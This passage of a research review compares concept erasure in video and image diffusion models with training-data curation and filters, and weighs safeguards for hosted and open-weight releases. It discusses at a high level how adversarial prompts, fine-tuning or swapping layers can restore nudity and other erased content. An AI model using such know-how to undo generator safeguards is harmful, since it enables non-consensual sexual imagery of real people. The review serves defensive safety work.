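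The table shows the results for ten objects, nudity and five public figures. Face similarity measures how closely the generated face matches the real person's, and unrelated faces score near zero.

| | Wan2.2-5B, before | Wan2.2-5B, after | CogVideoX-2B, before | CogVideoX-2B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with the erased object | 61.8% | 12.8% | 56.2% | 7.1% |
| Frames with nudity | 67.3% | 11.1% | 56.1% | 14.6% |
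| Face similarity | 0.496 | 0.015 | 0.464 | 0.180 |

In Wan2.2-5B, the share of frames showing French horns fell from 70.4% to 7.8%, but gas pumps still appeared in 31.6% and churches in 27.2%. Motion smoothness hardly changed. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts for nudity, the rate fell from 69.6% to 25.6% in Wan2.2-5B but only from 31.8% to 22.2% in CogVideoX-2B.

For nudity in Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR chose block 18. A simple classifier could tell prompts with nudity from prompts without it at every depth, but its error rate fell from 4.5% at the first block to 0.5% at block 18. In a separate test of every second block, edits to blocks 2 to 16 left nudity in at most 11.2% of frames. However, the score for how well the video matched its prompt fell from 23.1 to 11.0 or less. Blocks 18 to 22 left more nudity, 13.4% to 32.9%, but kept the score between 16.5 and 19.3. Some of the drop is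 intended, because the prompt still asks for nudity. The later blocks therefore offered a gentler edit, not a more thorough one. (Block 18 itself left 32.9% in this test, compared with 11.1% in the main result, so the settings probably differed.)

The evidence for a best layer is weaker for objects. CLEAR chose block 2 for removing springer spaniels, but they remained in 4.8% of frames. Using block 12, which was found by trial and error, removed them completely with similar picture quality.

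CLEAR also doesn't locate anything in the video backbone, which only receives different text vectors. The same method cut nudity in FLUX images from 74% to 18%. CLEAR probably transfers easily because image and video generators use similar text encoders.

### Editing inside the video backbone

In *T2VUnlearning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an edit into the backbone. They had noticed that a model trained to forget "beagle dog" still generated beagles when the prompt also mentioned a grassy lawn. Video services usually have a language model expand the user's request into a long description, so an edit has to work on detailed prompts too.

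Their training target is the same as ESD's, with velocity in place of noise, but they generate the training clips from long, varied prompts. They insert a small adapter after every attention layer and add two terms to the loss. One preserves a related concept, such as clothed people. The other limits where in the picture the adapters act:

Localization loss = average over layers of ‖o ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

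Here o is the adapter's output, and M is 1 where the video's tokens attend strongly to the concept's words and 0 elsewhere. M confines the edit to a region of the picture, but it doesn't identify a part of the network, since every attention layer has an adapter.

Removing one ingredient at a time on HunyuanVideo showed what each contributes. The last column is a benchmark score for drawing ordinary objects.

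| Version | Frames with nudity | Object score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without long training prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without the localization term | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without the preservation term | 8.4% | 68.4 |

Both protective terms let some nudity back in, so the method gives up some erasure to keep other content intact.

CleanVideo adapts the strength of the edit while the clip forms. Liao and colleagues had observed that a concept appears gradually and occupies different regions in different frames. Their modules, which sit in the backbone's transformer blocks, change the activity h by

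h′ = h + Rᵀ(g ⊙ (Ah + b − Rh))

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions, four in CogVideoX-2B and 12 in the larger models. Rh is the current activity along them, and Ah + b is the activity that would suit a harmless substitute, such as a swimsuit. The gate g sets how far to move from the first to the second. It is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which depend mainly on the forming video, the denoising step and the prompt. If two of them are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the gate is about 0.08, so the video hardly changes.

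The table gives the share of clips in which Liao and colleagues found nudity in at least one frame. SafeSora's prompts come from people, while Ring-A-Bell's are adversarial. Negative prompting steers generation away from a text that lists unwanted content, and SAFREE moves the vectors of sensitive words away from unsafe directions. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does both more selectively. None of these three methods needs training.

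| Method | SafeSora, CogVideoX-2B | SafeSora, HunyuanVideo | Ring-A-Bell, CogVideoX-2B | Ring-A-Bell, HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.7% | 61.6% |
| Negative prompting | 22.7% | 24.6% | 29.7% | 58.4% |
| SAFREE | 17.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 55.3% |
| VideoEraser | 10.8% | 14.4% | 9.6% | 34.7% |
| T2VUnlearning | 7.5% | 17.8% | 5.8% | 37.3% |
| CleanVideo | 1.7% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 7.9% |

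The test clips had only 17 frames, so these rates don't show whether nudity would appear later in a longer clip. Recovery attacks produced nudity much more often than ordinary prompts did. On 100 prompts chosen because they produced nudity, attacks recovered it from CogVideoX-2B with CleanVideo in 22% and 28% of clips, compared with 47% and 61% without an edit. These attacks left the modules in place, but someone who controls the code could remove them.

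CleanVideo did little damage to unrelated videos. Of 16 quality measures on CogVideoX-2B, the largest drop was in showing the requested human action, from 93.8% to 89.5%. Motion smoothness barely changed, from 0.872 to 0.868, and this was not because the clips had become static. However, measurements of continuity vary between teams. For T2VUnlearning on HunyuanVideo, Ye and colleagues found that subject consistency, which measures whether the main subject keeps its appearance, fell from 95.5 to 94.7, while Liao and colleagues found that it fell from 97.5 to 88.2.

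Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, use one method for both image and video transformers and report better temporal consistency than earlier edits. This suggests that erasure can transfer between the two. But none of these results shows that the concept is located in a particular part of a video backbone. Neither T2VUnlearning nor CleanVideo compares its edit with the same edit in other blocks.

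### Why training-free methods struggled with harder prompts

In a long prompt, the words that SAFREE leaves unchanged, such as those for skin, pose and setting, can still lead the model to generate nudity. Ye and colleagues tested HunyuanVideo on their own long prompts and found nudity in 48.4% of frames with SAFREE, 55.4% with negative prompting and 12.7% after their edit.

Negative prompting has another weakness, which Xu and colleagues point out. It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted text u:

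Guided prediction = ε̂(zₜ, t, u) + s · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, u)]

If an adversarial prompt c produces nearly the same prediction as u, the bracket shrinks to nearly zero, leaving the prediction for the unwanted content. VideoEraser avoids this by keeping the empty prompt as its starting point and subtracting a separate term for u.

Lack of training is only part of the explanation. When trained without long prompts, Ye and colleagues' edit left nudity in 50.7% of frames, slightly more than SAFREE did. On HunyuanVideo, VideoEraser also did slightly better than T2VUnlearning on both of Liao and colleagues' test sets. A method's success seems to depend most on whether it covers the many ways of describing a concept and responds to what the model is generating.

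### Public figures

CLEAR's face results measure how well each target was removed, but not whether other faces changed. They also include some easy cases, such as Angela Merkel, who scored 0.15 in the unedited Wan2.2-5B, so there was little likeness to remove. The paper interprets scores below zero as active steering away from a person, but unrelated faces can also fall slightly below zero.

Ye and colleagues erased one of five public figures at a time and measured the other four as well.

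| Model | Average similarity before | Erased face after | Other faces after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.258 | 0.091 | 0.189 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.385 | 0.116 | 0.254 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.414 | 0.174 | 0.380 |

In CogVideoX-5B, faces that weren't meant to be erased lost about a third of their similarity. HunyuanVideo preserved those faces much better but erased less. For example, Joe Biden's score fell only from 0.399 to 0.299. Like the tests on still pictures, these tests start from a famous name and don't cover private people.

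### Violence, movement and uploaded pictures

There is little evidence on violence. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score videos from AnimateDiff, an older U-Net generator. VideoEraser lowered the score for pornography from 90.0 to 29.4, but the score for violence only from 75.7 to 42.7. Liao and colleagues tested blood with 24 prompts and static gore with 12. The share of clips showing blood fell from 84% to 14%, and gore from 91% to 35%. They left out violent actions because their method needs a clear harmless substitute for each prompt. CLEAR's experiments did not include violence.

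*Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closest to testing harm that unfolds over time. It sets the vectors for a violent verb to zero in the cross-attention of all 30 blocks of Wan2.1, then measures how clearly the movement still appears. Kicking, pushing, biting, slapping and headbutting weakened, but punching became very slightly stronger. The model can evidently produce a punch without the verb, perhaps by using the rest of the prompt, so zeroing the verb's vectors is not a reliable edit. The study also examines the signal that gives each patch its position in time, which image models lack.

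Video generators may have parts that specialize in movement. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) reports that some attention heads follow movement between frames, while others handle the layout within a frame. But editing a head that follows all movement would be a poor way to erase punching, since waving and dancing may depend on it too.

When a video generator starts from a picture, unsafe content can enter through the picture and bypass the text encoder. *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first detects unsafe concepts in the picture and text together. It then removes those concepts from the text vectors during the early denoising steps and has an image editor alter the starting picture. Ma, Cai and colleagues tested it on a version of CogVideoX with 100 unsafe requests, 25 in each of four categories.

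| Safeguard | Harmful videos, all requests | Sexual | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| SAFREE, text only | 80% | 100% | 76% |
| Picture editing only | 62% | 60% | 80% |
| Both parts of ConceptGuard | 10% | 8% | 16% |

Neither input was enough on its own. Suppressing randomly chosen concepts from a single category also reduced the overall rate to 60–68%, so some of the improvement may come from general disruption. ConceptGuard cleans the inputs and leaves the model's abilities in place. The starting pictures were synthetic, so the test did not cover sexual videos made from a real person's photograph. The main tests of CLEAR, T2VUnlearning and CleanVideo used written prompts.

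### Testing for a mechanism in the backbone

LoCo has already located concepts in an autoregressive video model. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) offers a technique for diffusion transformers, which is to swap internal activity between runs one layer at a time. Using this technique, the paper finds that certain middle layers strongly affect the outcome of a reasoning task.

Researchers could do the same with a punch and a handshake, keeping the people, setting and starting noise the same. They would copy one block's activity from the handshake run into the punch run and check whether the punch disappears while the rest of the scene stays the same. They would then repeat the search with a paraphrase or a starting picture that produces the punch without the verb. If the same blocks mattered each time, the backbone would probably use the same mechanism to generate a punch whatever the input.

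The next step would be to edit those blocks using only written prompts and, for comparison, make an equally strong edit in the same number of random blocks. Judges would need to watch both whole clips and clips with shuffled frames to confirm that they were detecting the movement and not just a raised fist. If the located edit also stopped punches in videos that started from a picture, while leaving waving and handshakes intact, it would have changed more than the model's response to text. If punches returned in those videos, the edit would have blocked only the written request.

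## How editing compares with curation and filters in hosted and open-weight models

An edit that blocks only written requests for a concept can still be useful if other safeguards block the other ways of generating it. How much the edit adds depends on what curation and filters already stop, and on whether users have the weights. The figures in the table come from different models and prompts, so they show the rough size of each effect but can't be used to rank the approaches.

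| | Editing the trained model | Curating the training data | Filtering prompts and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Chosen concepts, most reliably famous names | Mainly content a model must see to learn, such as nudity | Anything its classifiers recognize, including harmful arrangements of harmless things |
| Cost | From about a second to two days of computing per concept, plus testing | Labelling the whole collection and training from scratch | Extra computing on every request |
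| Response to a newly found harm | Minutes to days | The next full training run | As soon as the operator updates a rule or classifier |
| Collateral loss | Related content gets worse or disappears | Little measured loss from removing 1.2% of images, more from removing a broad subject | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | Recovery rates from under 10% to over 90% | Up to about a third fewer unsafe pictures | Under 1% of pictures passed both of OpenAI's checks in April 2026 |
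| Who can undo it | Anyone with the weights | Anyone with the weights, by further training | Only the operator of a hosted service, but any user of a downloaded model |

Curation is the slowest of the three and hard to do completely. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* tests it on one narrow task, removing every picture of a child from the training data so that a generator cannot combine children with sexual content. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94% of the pictures of children. On a collection of 34 million images, the detector the researchers chose took nine days on eight high-end processors. It removed 26.7% of the images, although only about 12% showed children, and still left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. Models trained on filtered data were also worse at drawing related subjects, such as playgrounds.

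### The 2025 benchmark of erasure for unsafe content

Chen and colleagues applied 13 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with nudity, violence and horror as the targets. They took 5,637 prompts from I2P and three other collections, generated 8,015 pictures with each method and had a vision-language model look for unsafe content. Their main score is the share of the original model's unsafe pictures that an edit eliminates:

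Erasure proportion = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

N is the number of unsafe pictures, so a negative score means the edited model produced more of them than the original. The table gives scores for ten of the methods. "Guidance" is the run-time method of Schramowski and colleagues. The times are for erasing one concept.

| Method | Erasure proportion, ordinary prompts | Erasure proportion, adversarial prompts | Training time |
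|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, strongest setting | 91.8% | 96.1% | none |
| Negative prompting | 71.7% | 34.3% | none |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 10 hours |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 55.9% | 8 minutes |
| Guidance, medium setting | 58.4% | 32.0% | none |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 1 minute |
| Concept Ablation | 29.0% | 22.2% | 2 minutes |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | 2 minutes |
| SPM | 5.5% | 5.8% | 2.6 hours |
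| ESD-u | 5.4% | 24.4% | 7 minutes |

The columns for ordinary and adversarial prompts come from different edits, so the several methods that appear to do better against adversarial prompts may not actually handle them better. For the ordinary prompts, each method had to erase a list of 14 keywords at once, from "nudity" to "distorted face". For the adversarial prompts, Chen and colleagues used a separate edit for each theme. ESD-u suffered most from the long list. When erasing only "nudity", it eliminated 72% of the nude pictures on I2P, but similar edits eliminated only 15% of the violent pictures and 7% of the horror. A developer who wants to remove several kinds of content therefore can't rely on a method's published result for nudity.

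Horror was the hardest theme for most methods to remove. With short keyword lists, AdvUnlearn eliminated 82% of nudity and 78% of violence on I2P, but only 44% of horror. Chen and colleagues suggest that horror depends more on mood and symbolism than on objects that an edit can target.

Some of the high resistance scores came with worse images. FID on everyday captions (lower is better) was 17.8 after ESD-u, 33.4 with the strongest guidance and 51.2 after MACE. The CLIP score was 16.4 after MACE, compared with 23.8 for the strongest guidance, so MACE may resist adversarial prompts partly because its images no longer follow their prompts. The scores probably overstate resistance, since the adversarial prompts were not tuned to each edited model.

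In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues recommend run-time methods when time is short or training images are scarce, because an operator can adjust the methods' strength without retraining. They recommend adversarial training for services likely to face determined attackers. They consider run-time methods unsuitable for open-source releases because users can remove them. More training images rarely helped much, and MACE and Concept Ablation worked about as well with 20 images as with larger sets.

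A blocklist of bad words would miss most I2P prompts, and the benchmark suggests it would also block many harmless requests. One of the four collections consists of 500 highly toxic sentences from the message board 4chan. People labeled only 23% of the resulting pictures unsafe, compared with 41% for I2P.

### The missing three-way comparison

None of the studies closest to this question tests an edit, a filter and curated training on the same model with the same prompts. Chen and colleagues compared edits with curation by running the curated Stable Diffusion 2.1 on their four prompt collections. It produced only 2.2% fewer unsafe pictures than version 1.4, a much smaller reduction than most of the edits achieved. Nudity fell by 3.9%, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had found that version 2.0 roughly halved the number of exposed body parts on I2P. The two studies used different releases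 and different detectors. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to detect "seductive" content as well as nudity, so it may have flagged people who were fully dressed.

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine edits and run-time defences, plus five filters, but did not retrain a model on curated data. Their 6,432 prompts are a harder test than I2P. They removed any prompt that failed to produce the intended content in two capable generators, and 74% of the resulting pictures were risky, compared with 32% for I2P. They counted a safeguard as failing on a prompt if either of two pictures showed the risky content.

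No single filter recognized all the risks, and the edits were just as uneven. UCE lowered the failure rate for violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 74.2% to 37.5%, and RECE lowered it to 20.0%. SPEED cut the rate for political figures from 91.4% to 20.1%, but the rate for copyrighted cartoon characters rose from 82.6% to 85.4%. Someone choosing an edit by its average score would miss failures like this.

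Researchers could now run the missing experiment with the models that Friedrich and colleagues trained. They would apply the same edit to the model trained without unsafe images and to the one trained with 1.2% unsafe images, then score pictures from the edited and unedited versions of both, with and without a filter. This would give eight combinations on one architecture and one set of prompts. The results would show whether an edit still helps when the training data is clean and a filter is running, or mostly stops pictures that curation or the filter would have stopped anyway.

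### What an attacker has to spend

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* gives a definition of security that explains why hosted and open-weight models need different safeguards. A model counts as secure against a particular attacker if

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one picture, and t_max is how long the developer wants the safeguard to hold out. Q is the number of attempts the attacker needs for a chosen chance of success, α. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, Q is the smallest n for which

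1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

A customer of a hosted service usually can't alter the model, so the provider aims to make Q very large. With an open-weight model, an attacker can spend time on t₁ to lower Q. The paper therefore concludes that altering an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch.

The researchers tested curation by this standard, using pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. After they filtered pictures of children out of the training data, a user still needed at most 12 attempts to generate a child wearing glasses. Fine-tuning the filtered model brought the number of attempts back to roughly that of the unfiltered model. They conclude that current filtering for children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Their models were much smaller than commercial generators, and glasses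 may be easier to combine with a child than sexual content. But the detectors used for filtering would also miss more pictures in a larger dataset.

### Hosted services

The provider of a hosted service can change every layer and see how people use the service, but this only helps if the provider uses that control. According to Kamachee and colleagues, in late December 2025 people widely used the image editor of Grok, xAI's closed model, to sexualize pictures of real people without their consent. The editor produced up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

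Suppose a service that accepts uploaded photographs discovers the same kind of misuse. Its options differ in how soon they could help.

1. On the first day, it can tighten the filters on the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture. OpenAI's published tests make this the best-supported first step. The cost is that the service will refuse more harmless pictures of people in swimwear or underwear.
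2. It can limit repeated attempts. If 1% of attempts succeed, a user needs 299 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one unsafe picture. Suspending the account after 20 suspicious attempts lowers that chance to about 18%. Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from refusals, and some will open new accounts.
3. Within days, it can edit the generator to make nudity less likely. Erasing the victims' names would not help, because the photograph supplies the face.
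4. At the next training run, it can remove more sexual images from the data, the kind of content that responded most to curation in the experiments of Friedrich and colleagues.

The edit is the least certain of these steps, because nearly all published nudity rates come from written prompts. The provider would have to test it on uploaded photographs of synthetic people or volunteers, and should also measure what users see after all the filters have run. Suppose 0.9% of test requests end in an unsafe picture without the edit, and the edit prevents 70% of unsafe generations. If the filters miss the same share of the remaining unsafe pictures as before, the rate falls to 0.27%. If the remaining unsafe pictures are the ones the filters tend to miss, the rate could stay close to 0.9%, and the edit would not be worth its damage to harmless pictures.

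Two safeguards can also interfere with each other. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) warns against assuming that guidance will add protection to an edited model. A plausible explanation is that guidance relies on the generator's representation of the unwanted content, which an edit may have changed.

BLOCK uses little enough time and memory to be practical for a service that expects to erase many concepts over time. Kumar and colleagues report that its transcoder adds between 0.17 and 0.60 seconds per picture and at most 2.4 gigabytes of memory. When they removed ten styles one after another, BLOCK lost quality gradually, while UCE and LocoEdit deteriorated sharply because each change to the weights added to the damage from earlier ones. A provider would still need far longer to test each erasure than to make it.

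### Open-weight models

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can release a safer version but can't recall the copies that people already have. An edit therefore has to come before the first release to affect every copy. Editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 now protects only people who choose to use the edited version, because the original is still available.

#### Does a built-in safeguard persist?

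Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as non-removable, even when users have the weights, because the transcoder replaces a layer that the generator needs. A user who deletes SAeUron's autoencoder gets the original model back, while a user who deletes BLOCK's transcoder is left with a generator that can't receive its text input properly. This is an advantage over an add-on module or a filter, but only against deletion.

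A user could also replace the transcoder with the original layer, which would restore the unedited model because BLOCK never trains the backbone. That layer is included in the public releases of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity. If a developer published only an edited model, users would have to train a replacement layer or fine-tune the backbone. The paper's robustness tests use prompt attacks. On one set of prompts, BLOCK reduced the attack success rate from 58.1% to 25.2% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 28.4% to 15.6% in FLUX. These results don't show how much work it would take to undo the edit by changing the weights.

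An edit spread through the backbone leaves no single part to swap out, but fine-tuning can still weaken it. *SPQR* (2025) tests edited models after they are fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Models made safe with ESD, AdvUnlearn, STEREO or RECE produced harmful or explicit pictures again after this fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn and STEREO use adversarial training, so resistance to adversarial prompts did not guarantee resistance to ordinary fine-tuning.

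Some newer methods try to slow relearning. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that resisted up to 2,500 updates of fine-tuning on sexual content, while the model could still learn from harmless images. That is much better than the edits Li and colleagues tested on Van Gogh's style, most of which had nearly failed after 100 updates. But 2,500 updates is still a small obstacle compared with training from scratch, and Friedrich and colleagues ran 20,000 updates of fine-tuning to make their models' pictures more attractive.

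#### What delay achieves

Kamachee and colleagues argue that even a removable safeguard reduces harm, because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite counts from the model-sharing site Civitai, which listed 37,075 variants tagged as not safe for work for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 19,015 for SDXL, but only 186 for the curated 2.x versions.

Curation explains only part of that gap. For every 100 variants without the tag, there were 49 with it for version 1.x and 20 for version 2.x. These ratios imply that 1.x had about 100 times as many variants of every kind, so most of the gap is because 2.x was unpopular. But the two causes are hard to separate. Some users wrote that they had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content, and others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles.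 A safeguard that works by driving users to another model protects people only if that model is safer too.

#### What developers report doing before release

Kamachee and colleagues also checked the technical reports and licences of ten popular open-weight video generators. Only the developers of Wan and CogVideoX reported filtering sexual content from the training data, Wan's in one sentence of their report and CogVideoX's only by email. Two developers reported testing for sexual content, CogVideoX's again by email and Nvidia in its report on Cosmos. None mentioned editing the model to suppress such content, making the model resistant to tampering or releasing it in stages. Five licences prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery, but a developer can do little to enforce a licence on a model that people run privately.

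Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, and the search covered only documents in English. A brief statement about safeguards is also weak evidence of protection. Despite Wan's reported filtering, its models accounted for 40% of the search results on three Reddit forums for sexual content, compared with 16% on three general ones. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning would restore a model's ability to generate sexual content, the most relevant test for an open-weight release.

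#### A release decision

A developer who wants to make it harder to produce sexual pictures of real people with an open-weight image generator can't use filters as the main protection, because users can turn them off. Including a filter still takes little effort, and it is useful for businesses that will leave it on.

Developers should curate the training data first, spending most of the effort on nudity and sexual content. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from curation, and a user who wants the missing content must then train the model to produce it. If the design uses a separate text encoder, developers should also choose a safer one before training. In the same experiments, the safer encoder's advantage persisted after fine-tuning.

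An edit is worth adding if the trained model still generates nudity, but good results on test prompts do not justify relying on it. Before release, the developer should fine-tune copies of the edited and unedited models in the same way, first on harmless pictures and then on lawful adult content under controlled conditions. The edit adds a real obstacle if nudity takes much longer to return in the edited copy. If it returns equally fast in both, the edit protects only against people who never adapt the model.

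The developer could then offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing the weights. Kamachee and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because it shows how people try to misuse a model while the developer can still change it. If testers keep finding easy ways to produce sexual pictures of real people, the developer can retrain the model or keep it hosted.
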